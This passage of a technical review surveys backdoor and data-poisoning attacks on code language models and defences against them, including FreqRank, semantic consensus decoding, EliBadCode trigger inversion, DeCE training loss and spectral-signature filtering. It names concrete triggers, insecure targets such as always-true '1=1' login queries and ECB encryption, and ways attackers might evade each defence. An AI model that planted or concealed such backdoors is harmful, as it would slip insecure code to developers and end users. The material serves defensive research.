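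A backdoor that makes a model suggest insecure code may change only a small part of the answer. Suppose two tokens in a 100-token completion specify a weak encryption setting. Hiding the trigger might cut the model's confidence in those two from 0.95 to 0.05, but its average confidence across the completion would fall by only 0.018. Hiding an ordinary statement could easily change the average more, because the model would lose information about what to write.

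Averaging also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a hosted coding assistant may not provide. A defender who sees only the generated text can still compare several answers, and one who controls how the model generates text can compare its predictions for two versions of the same request.

### Looking for text that keeps coming back

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with a method called FreqRank. The method assumes that a backdoor keeps producing the same malicious text even when the rest of the request changes.

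FreqRank inserts ten different snippets of code or text into the request, one at a time, and collects the model's ten answers. It keeps the ten longest strings that the answers have in common and sorts them by how many answers contain each one.

Both length and frequency matter. Suppose `return` appears in all ten answers, a long malicious line in nine, and an even longer loop in three. Sorting by frequency alone would put `return` first, and sorting by length alone would put the loop first. Keeping only long strings and then sorting by frequency puts the malicious line first.

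Once a developer recognises the malicious string, FreqRank looks for the trigger by gathering the requests that produced the string and ranking the text they have in common. The developer can confirm a suspected trigger by adding it to new requests. An automated version skips the human review by testing the top three strings in turn. If none leads to a working trigger, it treats the model as clean.

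Borana and colleagues backdoored three models for code completion, generation and summarisation. They fine-tuned CodeLlama and CodeGemma on 90,000 Python examples per task, 6% of them poisoned. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they hid instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer gives a model before any request. The trigger was the invented word `###peramaull`, which made the models add a line that divides by zero or, in summaries, a fixed sentence. On average, it worked on 86.6% of triggered requests.

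In tests on 100 triggered requests per model and task, the malicious string ranked first 69% of the time and in the top five 98%. Sorting by length alone ranked it first 33% of the time. With three modified requests instead of ten, the top-five rate was 81%. FreqRank could usually identify the trigger from as few as four requests, even when half of the requests in the pool were clean and had produced the malicious string by accident.

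The automated version could find the malicious string at most 93% of the time, because the string ranked in the top three only that often. Borana and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for unpoisoned models, whose answers also repeat. Generating ten extra answers per request also takes substantial computing time. Their models took 12 to 19 seconds per answer, so ten would take two to three minutes if run one after another.

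FreqRank's main weakness is its assumption about the output. A line that divides by zero stands out in almost any program, but a weak encryption setting may be too short to rank among the ten longest common strings. It may also appear in legitimate code, so a developer who saw it might not recognise it as malicious. Borana and colleagues acknowledge that FreqRank may also miss a backdoor that removes a line, such as a safety check, because there is no inserted text to find. AFRAIDOOR's triggers would be equally difficult to find because their names vary.

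### Comparing two versions of a request

The second approach, *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), was designed for models that write Verilog. Verilog describes hardware, and nobody can patch a chip after it has been manufactured. In the paper's tests, the malicious output was a two-line addition that secretly copies an input signal. It doesn't change what the circuit does, so functional tests don't catch it.

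The defence depends on Yang and colleagues' hypothesis that attackers prefer to put triggers in the non-functional parts of a request, such as "security" or "clean code", rather than in functional requirements, such as "8-bit synchronous counter". They argue that changing a functional requirement could make the circuit fail its tests, and that attackers can't predict which functions their victims will ask for.

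The team trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to extract the functional requirements. During generation, the main model predicts each token twice, once from the full request and once from the extracted version. Its raw scores for every possible next token are called logits. The defence combines the two sets of logits as follows:

combined = extracted + w × (full − extracted)

w = e^(−βD)

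D is the root mean square difference between the two sets of logits, and β, which is 1.5 by default, controls how strongly the defence reacts to that difference. With the default β, if the two predictions are close, with D = 0.1, w is 0.86 and the full request has most of the influence. If they differ widely, with D = 2, w falls to 0.05 and the model relies almost entirely on the extracted version.

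Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data for three code models with about 7 billion parameters each. The triggers for the three attacks were the rare word "cf" inserted three times, the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the word "security". The table shows average attack success rates on two benchmarks when every request contains a trigger. Back-translation means translating the request into Chinese and back into English.

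| Benchmark | No defence | ONION, deleting five words | Back-translation | Paraphrasing | Semantic consensus decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, 156 tasks | 89.2% | 60.3% | 68.6% | 23.9% | 2.2% |
| ResBench, 56 tasks | 92.9% | 11.9% | 48.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Yang and colleagues report a headline figure of 1.39% for ResBench, but it uses CodeLlama results that match β = 2.5, a stricter setting than the default. The table gives the result for the default.

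Rewriting a request often failed because the trigger's meaning remained. When GPT-5 paraphrased "security" as "secure", one model still produced the malicious code in 61% of those cases on ResBench. The defence did better in other tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder, it kept average attack success below 5% at poisoning rates from 1% to 10% and at model sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Without the defence, average attack success rose with model size, from 79% to 94%.

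Yang and colleagues also report that the defence preserved or improved the share of generated circuits that passed their tests. The largest gain, from 35.3% to 44.2% for CodeLlama on VerilogEval, is doubtful because the defended model may have been scored on a smaller and perhaps easier set of tasks. Its results for individual attacks, such as 43.18% and 47.62%, are impossible with 156 tasks but possible with 132 and 84 respectively. The gains for the other two models were 0.2 and 3.0 points. These tests also used requests with triggers, so they don't directly measure the effect on ordinary requests.

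The extractor can lose information that an honest user wanted. The word "efficient", for example, may be decoration or a real design constraint. Two engineers judged the extractor's output for 100 requests and found 80 complete, 17 slightly flawed and 3 badly flawed. Removing the whole description and keeping only the circuit's name, inputs and outputs stopped every attack at β = 1.5, but the share of working circuits fell from 45.9% to 17.1%.

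### Can a stronger trigger get through?

Yang and colleagues give a proof that a trigger can shift the combined logits by at most 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at the default setting. A stronger trigger increases the difference between the two predictions, which reduces w.

The proof assumes that D is as large as the shift in the malicious token's logit, but D averages over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and a trigger raises the logit of only one token, by 8. Then D is 8 ÷ √32,000, or about 0.045, and w is about 0.94, so a shift of about 7.5 remains. Real triggers probably disturb many logits at once, which would help explain the good experimental results, but the proof doesn't rule out a narrowly targeted one.

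An attacker could get around the defence more simply by disguising the trigger as a functional requirement. Yang and colleagues give the example of a request for a debug output port, which the extractor might keep as a genuine requirement. They did not test such an attack, and they recommend combining their method with functional tests and checks for hardware trojans.

The defence adds a second prediction for every token, although Yang and colleagues report generating 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on one high-end graphics card. It also requires control over how the model generates text, so the company running a hosted assistant could use it but an ordinary customer could not. Code completion would be harder to protect this way because the request is mostly the code around the cursor, and almost all of that code is functional.

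## Reconstructing a trigger and unlearning it: EliBadCode

Someone with access to a model's weights can try to repair the model once, by reconstructing the trigger and making the model unlearn it, instead of cleaning every request. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes EliBadCode, a tool that does this for code-understanding models. It needs some clean examples but not the original training data.

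### Trigger inversion as a search problem

The defender looks for a short sequence of tokens *t* that makes the model answer *y* when inserted into many clean inputs. The score to minimise is

loss(*t*, *y*) = average over clean inputs *s* of −log P(the model answers *y* for *s* with *t* inserted)

The loss is near zero if *t* almost always produces the answer *y*. The defender repeats the search for every label. If the model has a backdoor, the best sequence for the attacker's label should have a much lower loss than the best sequence for any other label, which reveals both the target label and the trigger.

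Several features of code make the search difficult:

- Tokens are discrete. A search on an image can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the loss falls, but there is nothing halfway between `rb` and `get`.
- Names must stay valid, or the code won't compile.
- The defender doesn't know where in a function the attacker puts the trigger, or how long it is.
- The target may not be a label. In code search it is a word in the query, so EliBadCode has to search for the word and the trigger together.

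CodeBERT has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens.

### EliBadCode step by step

1. Restrict the vocabulary. A Java name can contain only letters, digits, `$` and `_`, so EliBadCode drops tokens that could not be part of one. This leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's tokens.
2. Choose a position in each clean sample. Mask each name in turn and measure how much the model's loss on the correct label changes. Pick the name that matters least.
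3. Search for tokens. Put five random tokens at the chosen position. For each token, use the gradient, which estimates how a replacement would affect the loss, to shortlist 64 replacements. Create about 64 new triggers by swapping one token in each, test them, and keep the best. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Compare the labels. Use an outlier test to check whether one label has an unusually low loss. If none does, treat the model as clean.
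5. Trim the result. Remove each token in turn and keep only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15.
6. Unlearn. Insert the trimmed trigger into a fifth of the clean examples, give them their correct labels, and train the model further on the whole set.

Restricting the vocabulary reduces the number of possible five-token sequences by a factor of about 320. When Sun and colleagues skipped this step, the search didn't find a useful trigger, and the attack still succeeded every time after unlearning.

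Choosing the right position helps the search avoid strings that fool the model by accident. In one function, the string `evalCodeoOpenraught` changed a backdoored detector's answer only when it replaced certain names, while the planted trigger `testo_init` worked in every position. Searching at a position where the model is less sensitive to name changes is therefore more likely to find the planted trigger. Choosing the position this way cut the search from 52 rounds to 25, although the repaired model was equally good without it.

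The token search is an existing algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which its inventors used to find text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests. The search tests only about 6,400 triggers per label.

Trimming matters because the search always returns five tokens, even if the real trigger is shorter. Suppose it returns `testo`, `init`, `Grid`, `Max` and `Row`, and only removing `testo` or `init` raises the loss noticeably. If the defender kept the other three, unlearning would also change how the model treats ordinary code that contains them. In the paper's test without trimming, accuracy fell from 62.57% to 60.98%, and to 54.92% on functions containing the extra tokens. Trimming could fail if either of two tokens were enough to activate the backdoor, since removing one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

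Sun and colleagues describe the unlearning step inconsistently. Their formula minimises the loss on clean examples minus the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label, which drives the model away from the attacker's answer. But they report using correct labels for the triggered examples in their experiments. In a yes-or-no task, both methods push the model in the same direction, but the subtracted loss can grow without limit, while training on correct labels has less and less effect once the model answers correctly.

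They train only the model's last layer, because changing all the weights with so little data can make a model forget its task.

### Results on 27 backdoored models

Sun and colleagues tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on three tasks with three attacks, poisoning 2% of the training data. The attacks were AFRAIDOOR, BADCODE with the ending `rb`, and CodePoisoner, which renames a function to `testo_init`. The table averages the results over the three models. Clean performance is accuracy for defect detection, F1 for clone detection and mean reciprocal rank for search. For search, the attack columns show how far down the results list the triggered snippet appears, so a higher figure after repair is better.

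| Task | Attack | Attack result before | Attack result after | Clean performance before | Clean performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodePoisoner | 99.0% | 0.9% | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| Defect detection | BADCODE | 99.8% | 2.6% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Defect detection | AFRAIDOOR | 95.9% | 10.3% | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| Clone detection | CodePoisoner | 100% | 4.7% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
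| Clone detection | BADCODE | 100% | 6.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| Clone detection | AFRAIDOOR | 94.4% | 15.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Code search | CodePoisoner | 9.6% down | 25.0% down | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Code search | BADCODE | 10.0% down | 25.2% down | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Code search | AFRAIDOOR | 10.2% down | 25.0% down | 0.81 | 0.81 |

EliBadCode's abstract reports an average accuracy loss of 0.01% in defect detection when defending against BADCODE, but the detailed results show a loss of 1.2 percentage points. The abstract's 0.01 may be a fraction, meaning about 1%, that was mislabeled as a percentage.

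The recovered trigger was essential to the repair. When Sun and colleagues trained the models poisoned by CodePoisoner and BADCODE further on the same clean data without the trigger, attacks on defect and clone detection still succeeded more than 92% of the time. The extra training improved clone detection about as much as EliBadCode did, so EliBadCode's gains there came from the additional data.

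EliBadCode only partly repaired code search. The backdoor raised triggered snippets from halfway down the list to about 10% from the top, and the repair moved them back only to 25%.

In defect detection, repair does more than return the model to normal. With CodeBERT and CodePoisoner, it cut the attack's success rate to 0.24%, far below the 30.82% that *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* reports for a clean CodeBERT detector. The repaired model was hardly more accurate than a clean one on ordinary code, so it has probably learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect. That is much safer than the backdoor, but a careful evaluation would compare the repaired model's success rate with a clean model's instead of aiming for zero.

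### How close the recovered triggers were

The recovered triggers only partly matched the real ones. For CodeBERT with the trigger `testo_init`, the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another) was 6 in defect detection and 5 in clone detection, down from 16 and 14 before trimming. The string `init` alone is six edits from `testo_init`. DBS, a trigger-inversion method for ordinary text, did worse, with distances of 19 and 14.

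A rough match was evidently enough for unlearning, though a person might not recognise the trigger from the recovered string. The string also doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model, since Chen and colleagues used trigger inversion to find natural backdoors in cleanly trained models.

EliBadCode is supposed to avoid this mistake by comparing labels. It raised no false alarms on six clean models, while DBS had a false positive rate of 50%. But with only six models, a method that wrongly flags 25% of clean models would still raise no false alarms about 18% of the time.

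Sun and colleagues also don't explain how their outlier test works for defect and clone detection, which have only two labels. A common version of the test measures how far each label's loss is from the median, but two losses are always equally far from their median, so neither can be an outlier. Their assumption that most labels are uninfected is also false if one of the two is infected.

### Longer triggers and what the repair requires

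To simulate an attacker who knows about EliBadCode, Sun and colleagues planted triggers of up to ten tokens, twice the length EliBadCode searches for. The attack success rate after repair rose only to 4.84% in defect detection and 9.16% in clone detection, because recovering part of the trigger was enough for the repair to work. An attacker could still use a trigger outside the restricted vocabulary that EliBadCode searches.

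EliBadCode also worked on a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, where the attack success rate in defect detection was 2.87% after repair. Finding a trigger took about 23 to 53 minutes on the three smaller models.

The threat model assumes a defender with only "a few clean samples", but the method needs more in practice. The search used 30 examples per label and failed with fewer than 20. Unlearning used clean data equal to 10% of the training set, or about 2,200 functions in defect detection. A firm that downloads a model for an unusual task may not have that many reliably labeled examples.

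### Unlearning can damage a model

EliBadCode's small loss of accuracy is not typical of unlearning on code. *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models* (2024) compared CodeBERT with BERT, a language model for ordinary text. Unlearning reduced attack success, but it degraded CodeBERT's performance significantly, and more than BERT's. The paper recommends penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for the model's normal work.

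Unlearning may be even harder for code generators. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested existing unlearning methods on a different problem, making models forget copyrighted code. The resulting models often refused to write code, repeated common tokens such as line breaks, or produced code with broken syntax. Training only the last layer, as EliBadCode does, is also less suitable for generators than for classifiers, because a generator's last layer determines every token of a program instead of one of a few labels.

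### DeCE: a repair that needs no trigger

A developer who still has the training data can avoid the search for a trigger by making the backdoor harder to learn. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, propose a training loss for this purpose called DeCE, which relies on "early learning", models' tendency to learn the main patterns in a dataset before they learn a backdoor.

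For each token, the ordinary loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token in the training example. DeCE changes both the label and the prediction:

*y′* = (1 − ε) *y* + ε ÷ V

*p′* = α^epoch × *p* + (1 − α^epoch) × *y′*

loss = −Σ *y′* log *p′*

Here *y* is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, V is the size of the vocabulary, and an epoch is one pass through the data. By default, α is 0.99 and ε is 0.1. DeCE mixes some of the answer into the model's prediction, and the share grows with each epoch. As a result, a token no longer produces a huge loss when the model gives it almost no probability.

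Yang and colleagues explain the effect through the gradient of the loss with respect to *p*. With the ordinary loss, the gradient's size is 1/*p*, which has no upper limit. With DeCE, ignoring ε, it cannot exceed α^epoch ÷ (1 − α^epoch), which is 99 in the first epoch and 4.5 in the twentieth.

However, the model's weights change in response to the push on its raw scores, which a final step turns into probabilities. The ordinary loss already limits that push to 1. The table shows its size for the token in the training example, again ignoring ε.

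| Probability before the update | Ordinary loss | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

DeCE makes the model learn very little from tokens it assigns very low probability, and this effect grows as training continues. This stops the model from learning a bizarre target, but it may also slow the learning of rare, correct code. The protection should be weaker if the attacker's token is already fairly likely, such as a widely used but insecure setting.

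### DeCE on code generation

Yang and colleagues tested DeCE on models that write Python or Java with embedded database queries. The attacker's target was a query containing the condition `1=1`, which is always true and lets someone log in without valid credentials. The table shows BLEU scores, with attack success rates in parentheses, for the Python dataset when the attacker poisoned 5% of its 1,600 training examples. The trigger was the rare word "bb" inserted three times.

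| Model | Trained on clean data | Poisoned, ordinary loss | Poisoned, DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 60.6 | 56.0 (57.0%) | 59.4 (0%) |
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 73.9 | 75.0 (98.2%) | 74.3 (0%) |
| CodeT5 | 75.3 | 70.6 (98.8%) | 70.3 (0%) |
| CodeT5+ | 76.1 | 72.0 (97.6%) | 75.3 (0%) |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 74.3 (98.8%) | 74.4 (0%) |

Attack success was also at or near zero with five other triggers, including AFRAIDOOR in a program-repair task, where CodeT5's rate fell from 95.6% to zero.

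DeCE reduced clean performance by varying amounts. With a single "bb" as the trigger, CodeT5's score on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also accounts for the code's structure, fell from 80.0 under the ordinary loss to 73.6 under DeCE. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama solved 32.9% after clean training, 26.8% after poisoning and 31.7% with DeCE. With DeCE's ε setting at zero, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ learned nothing useful, and their BLEU scores fell to zero. Raising α, another setting, improved BLEU but also made attacks more successful.

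DeCE did much worse in *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used it to protect a model that writes reasoning steps for a code generator to follow. The attack used bold text as its trigger and slightly changed an operator in the reasoning. At 6% poisoning, DeCE reduced attack success only from 72.73% to 68.18% on one benchmark and from 80.95% to 76.19% on another, while BLEU fell from 49.08 to 16.50 and from 46.33 to 16.77, respectively.

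These attack success rates match whole numbers of successful attacks out of 22 and 21, so DeCE apparently prevented only one attack on each benchmark. Those samples are too small to measure its effect precisely. The collapse in BLEU is harder to dismiss, but poorly chosen settings may have caused it, and Jin and colleagues were testing DeCE as a rival to their own defence. Still, the table of pushes would lead us to expect weak protection, because a slightly altered operator is a much less surprising target than a login query that accepts anyone.

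Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could beat DeCE by adding enough poison for the model to learn the backdoor early, when the limit is loose. They argue that so much poison would be easier to notice, but they did not test this.

### Where inversion stops

EliBadCode can recover only triggers that are strings inside names. It can't recover a dead-code trigger such as `if sin(x) < -2`, because its vocabulary excludes brackets and comparison signs. Sun and colleagues left out such triggers because people and static analysis can find them more easily, though compilers can't always prove that a line is dead. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) point out in *UNICORN* that inversion methods in general assume a particular form of trigger and so don't carry over to other kinds.

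Triggers that vary by file are harder because there is no single string to recover. AFRAIDOOR had the highest success rates after repair, but EliBadCode still stopped most of the attacks, possibly because a single recovered name activates much of the same behaviour as the many names in the poisoned files. Triggers written by a language model may be more difficult because, according to *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), they are almost always completely different from one poisoned example to the next. The coding-style triggers of Ye and colleagues don't use a string at all.

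A defender could instead unlearn a range of triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a method that inserts randomly drawn triggers into clean examples and trains the model to give the same prediction, and form a similar internal representation, with and without the trigger. The defender must still choose which triggers to draw from, and the method is not specific to code.

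A model may also contain more than one backdoor. Sun and colleagues assume that attackers would avoid this because it raises the risk of detection. EliBadCode recovers one trigger per label, so a second trigger for the same label could survive. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that unlearning one backdoor in a language model can suppress others, and it proposes planting harmless backdoors and then removing them to suppress any others. But an attacker could try to evade this by designing a backdoor that affects the model's activations very differently from the backdoors a defender is likely to remove.

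Code generators pose a more basic problem, because the search for a trigger needs a list of possible targets. A defect detector has only two labels, but a generator could produce any number of insecure lines, so a scanner for generators may do better to look for the target and leave the trigger unknown. Inversion doesn't help against poisoning without a trigger, such as files that teach a model to prefer an outdated encryption setting everywhere, because the model produces the attacker's output without any added text.

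## Poisoned code completion: why there is no wrong label to find

An attacker can teach a completion model to suggest insecure code without giving any training example a wrong answer. Schuster, Song and colleagues showed this in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) by making two models recommend outdated security settings. Defences that look for wrong labels therefore have none to find. Poisoned files can still contain other traces, such as repeated text, and several teams have tested whether defenders can detect these traces.

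### Three weak settings

Schuster and colleagues chose settings that programmers already get wrong:

- ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so that identical blocks remain recognisable.
- SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections.
- Too few iterations when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. The recommended minimum is 1,000.

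They trained two models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One used the design of GPT-2 and the other that of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its IntelliCode editor extension. Pythia predicts only names that follow a dot, such as `MODE_CBC` in `AES.MODE_CBC`, so it could not learn the iteration count.

The attacker never changes the victim's code. The trigger is the point in any program where the programmer has to choose a setting. Each poisoned file was an ordinary file with an added line that made the weak choice, and every attack used at least 800 such files. In data poisoning, the attacker only adds these files to the training corpus, while model poisoning requires access to the trained model to train it further on them.

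The table shows how often the model's top suggestion was the weak setting after data poisoning. Before the attacks, no figure was above 3.7%. An untargeted attack aims at all code, and a targeted attack aims at one project.

| Model | Weak setting | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, chosen project | Targeted attack, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 100% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
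| GPT-2 | Few iterations | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 39.5% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

Data poisoning did not reduce the models' general accuracy. The poisoned GPT-2 models had the right answer among their top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. On other names from the same encryption module as an attacked setting, however, the share of correct top suggestions fell from 60% to 50%, but a developer would have to test that module to notice.

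### Aiming at one project's files

Many projects have a line that appears in most of their files and almost nowhere else, such as a copyright notice or an import of the project's own module. In the targeted attacks, poisoned files that contained such a line used the weak option, and similar files without it used the safe one.

NetEase, a music downloader, starts each file with a comment containing the project's name. For one of its files, the clean GPT-2 model gave the encryption mode CBC a probability of 92.9% and the less secure ECB 3.8%. After model poisoning, it gave ECB 100%. On four files from other projects, the model's average confidence in ECB fell from 5.6% to zero, so tests on those files would have shown the poisoned model to be slightly safer than the original.

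Data poisoning was less precise than model poisoning. In the GPT-2 attacks, it made the weak setting the top suggestion in 22% to 25% of files outside the chosen project, compared with less than 1% for model poisoning. An attacker who can only publish files therefore risks being noticed by people they weren't targeting.

### What a label flip gives a defender

A flipped label doesn't match its function, so a defender can have the function labeled again and compare the two labels. A completion corpus has no separate label to check, because training treats whatever the programmer wrote next as correct, and in a file that uses ECB that is `MODE_ECB`.

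Relabelling the data doesn't help with code completion. Whether a function is vulnerable is a matter of fact, at least in principle, but ECB and CBC are both valid completions. If a trusted model prefers CBC, that shows only that CBC is more common. Models also often disagree with programmers. The clean GPT-2 model's top suggestion matched the programmer's choice of name 68.1% of the time, so a defender who treated every mismatch as suspicious would flag nearly a third of these choices.

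Searching for examples with unusually high loss is harder in code completion than in defect detection, because one poisoned token adds little to the loss of a whole file. If a defect detector is 95% sure that a function is vulnerable and the label is "safe", the loss for the whole example is 4.3 bits. A completion model that gives ECB a probability of 3.8% has a similar loss on that token, 4.7 bits, but the token is one among hundreds. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* reports a median perplexity of 2.37, or about 1.2 bits per token, for a small completion model trained on clean code. At that rate, a 500-token file would have a loss of about 620 bits, and changing CBC to ECB would add less than 1%. A single unusual variable name can easily add more. These figures come from different models, so the comparison is only rough.

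Activation clustering has the same problem with code completion as with method names, but more severely. There are tens of thousands of possible next tokens and hundreds of predictions per file, so the predictions have no natural groups. A defender could build a group by collecting every place where a program chooses an encryption mode. But clustering that group would at best separate weak choices from strong ones, and the weak cluster would mix honest mistakes with planted ones.

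Developers often write insecure code by mistake. SSLv3 was the default for some of Python's own client functions until 2016 and survives in old code. The clean GPT-2 model had ECB among its top five suggestions in every test file. A reviewer of *You Autocomplete Me* noticed that two of the three projects in its case studies were misusing encryption before anyone attacked them. Some code is insecure only in certain contexts. The web function `send_file`, for example, is dangerous only if a user can control which file it sends.

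The argument has a limit, because a defender doesn't have to know who wrote a piece of weak code or whether they meant harm. A developer could delete all weak code from the corpus, but this works only as well as the tool that recognises it.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures on completion models

Poisoned files might still produce unusual activations in the model, even if nothing in them is wrong. Schuster and colleagues tested this with activation clustering and the original, single-direction form of spectral signatures. They assumed an extremely strong defender who already had some of the attacker's files and used them to set up both methods. Each cell shows recall followed by the false positive rate.

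| Model | Attack | Weak setting | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | ECB | 86.0%, 81.0% | 80.0%, 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 75.0%, 45.0% | 43.0%, 48.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | ECB | 92.3%, 41.2% | 82.7%, 89.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | SSLv3 | 73.0%, 42.9% | 57.0%, 57.2% |
| Pythia | Untargeted | ECB | 100%, 87.5% | 39.0%, 54.8% |
| Pythia | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 100%, 33.6% | 98.0%, 20.5% |
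| Pythia | Targeted | ECB | 100%, 54.9% | 42.3%, 50.1% |
| Pythia | Targeted | SSLv3 | 99.7%, 44.5% | 100%, 17.8% |

A detector that flags files at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate. By that standard, spectral signatures did no better than chance in six of the eight tests. In the other two, both on Pythia with SSLv3, they found almost all the poison, so this attack left a clear trace in the model. Activation clustering beat chance in every test, although only slightly for untargeted ECB on GPT-2.

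Both methods would delete many clean files because of false positives. Even with the best result, a false positive rate of 17.8%, filtering a corpus of 500,000 files would delete about 89,000 clean ones. If the attacker had planted 800 files, fewer than 1% of the deleted files would be poisoned.

### Traces in the corpus itself

Some clues to poisoning can be found without a model. One is the number of poisoned files. Schuster and colleagues calculated that if the attacker put all 800 in one repository, only 1.5% of repositories would have more or bigger files. But repositories of that size supplied about 42% of the lines in the training corpus, so a developer can't simply drop them. The attacker could also spread the files over many repositories.

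Counting how often each setting appears is more promising. Only 2% of the repositories, about 56 out of 2,800, chose an AES encryption mode anywhere, so another 800 files that all chose ECB would probably outnumber the clean examples. But a defender has to know which setting to count, and the attacker has many weaknesses to choose from. The poisoned files would also stand out less in a corpus thousands of times larger.

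In a targeted attack, lines characteristic of the targeted project appear in files that don't belong to it. Schuster and colleagues tried a standard tool for measuring code similarity, which found slightly less overlap between the target and the poisoned files (42 lines on average) than between the target and random files (46). They expected a search for the characteristic lines to work, but each project would need its own search. Many projects are private, so the developer of a general model couldn't run the search for every project.

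### Detectors that find copies

In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger tested spectral signatures again on a newer completion model, a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen. They fine-tuned it on about 3 GB of Python and tested ten attacks. The trigger was usually a licence or copyright notice that the victims' files already contained.

The outlier scores did not clearly separate poisoned files from clean ones, and many clean files scored near the top. The method still looked useful, since discarding the highest-scoring 2% of files removed between 56% and 66% of the poison in nine of the ten attacks. The published recall and precision imply that poison made up about 2.5% of the data, so even a perfect ranking would have removed only about 80% of it. In the tenth attack, which used a more elaborate trigger, the same deletion removed 31% of the poison.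 Using up to ten directions instead of one changed the results little, unlike in the earlier tests on method naming.

Rubel and colleagues found that individual files' scores had little to do with the backdoor. They had built nine of the ten attacks from 40 real files each, making about 200 slightly different copies of every file. Unaltered copies scored about as high as altered ones, and some clean files that contained the trigger scored very low. The method seemed to be detecting the copies, which would explain why it did no better than random deletion when the poison contained almost no copies. In that case, catching 80% of the poisoned files meant discarding 86% of the dataset.

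The same pattern held for perplexity. Removing the 2% of files with the highest perplexity under a clean model caught at most 3.2% of the poison. The random tokens in poisoned files could raise their perplexity, but the effect was too small to see in files of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Removing the 2% with the lowest perplexity worked better, catching between 47% and 60% of the poison in the same nine attacks, because a model trained on many near-copies of a file assigns each copy unusually low perplexity. Without near-duplicates, recall fell to 1%.

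Removing near-duplicates before training is therefore a sensible first step, but it only makes the attack harder. Rubel and colleagues repeated six of their attacks without near-duplicates. Two became much less effective, but in the other four the model still produced the attacker's weak code in 46% to 64% of its answers to triggered prompts. The new poisoned files combined functions and surrounding code in unnatural ways, which may explain part of the decline.

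### Poison without a trigger

Detectors can look for a trigger or for many near-copies of an example. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested poisoning that had neither, building on an attack by Cotroneo and colleagues. The targets were models that write Python from plain-language descriptions. Each poisoned example kept its original description but replaced the secure code with vulnerable code that did the same job.

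The training set had 1,200 examples, 5% to 20% of them poisoned. The models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, a similar model that also learns from the structure of code. The table shows the results for CodeT5+, the model on which spectral signatures scored best, and for Semgrep, a static analysis tool that searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses. Semgrep searches the code directly, so its results don't depend on the model.

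| Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures: recall | Spectral signatures: precision | Semgrep: recall | Semgrep: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 14% | 58% | 30% |
| 10% | 21% | 21% | 61% | 54% |
| 15% | 25% | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 62% | 80% |

On CodeT5+, spectral signatures flagged about a tenth of the data at every poisoning rate. Flagging that much at random would catch about 10% of the poison, and the method caught about a quarter. On the other two models, its recall was close to chance or below it.

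This failure may have been almost inevitable because Improta computed the spectral scores from the encoder's output. In a model that turns descriptions into code, the encoder reads the description, which the attack leaves unchanged. A difference would appear in the decoder, which writes the code. The small signal on CodeT5+ may reflect only the subject of the descriptions, since every poisoned example was about a task in which security matters. A test on the decoder's representations would be fairer to the method.

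Activation clustering was unstable. Improta tried four versions, and the best F1 score on any model was 0.40, at 20% poisoning. On clean data, one version flagged 61% of the examples as poisoned and another flagged 1%.

The dataset is tiny by industrial standards, and Improta doesn't report how often the poisoned models wrote weak code. A poisoned example that barely affects a model would leave little trace inside it. The results therefore show that these detectors can miss weak training code, but not that they would miss a successful attack.

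### Searching for the weak code itself

Semgrep did best in Improta's test, and it needed no model. It still missed about four in ten poisoned examples, and its precision depended heavily on how much poisoned data there was. It raised 91 false alarms on the clean dataset.

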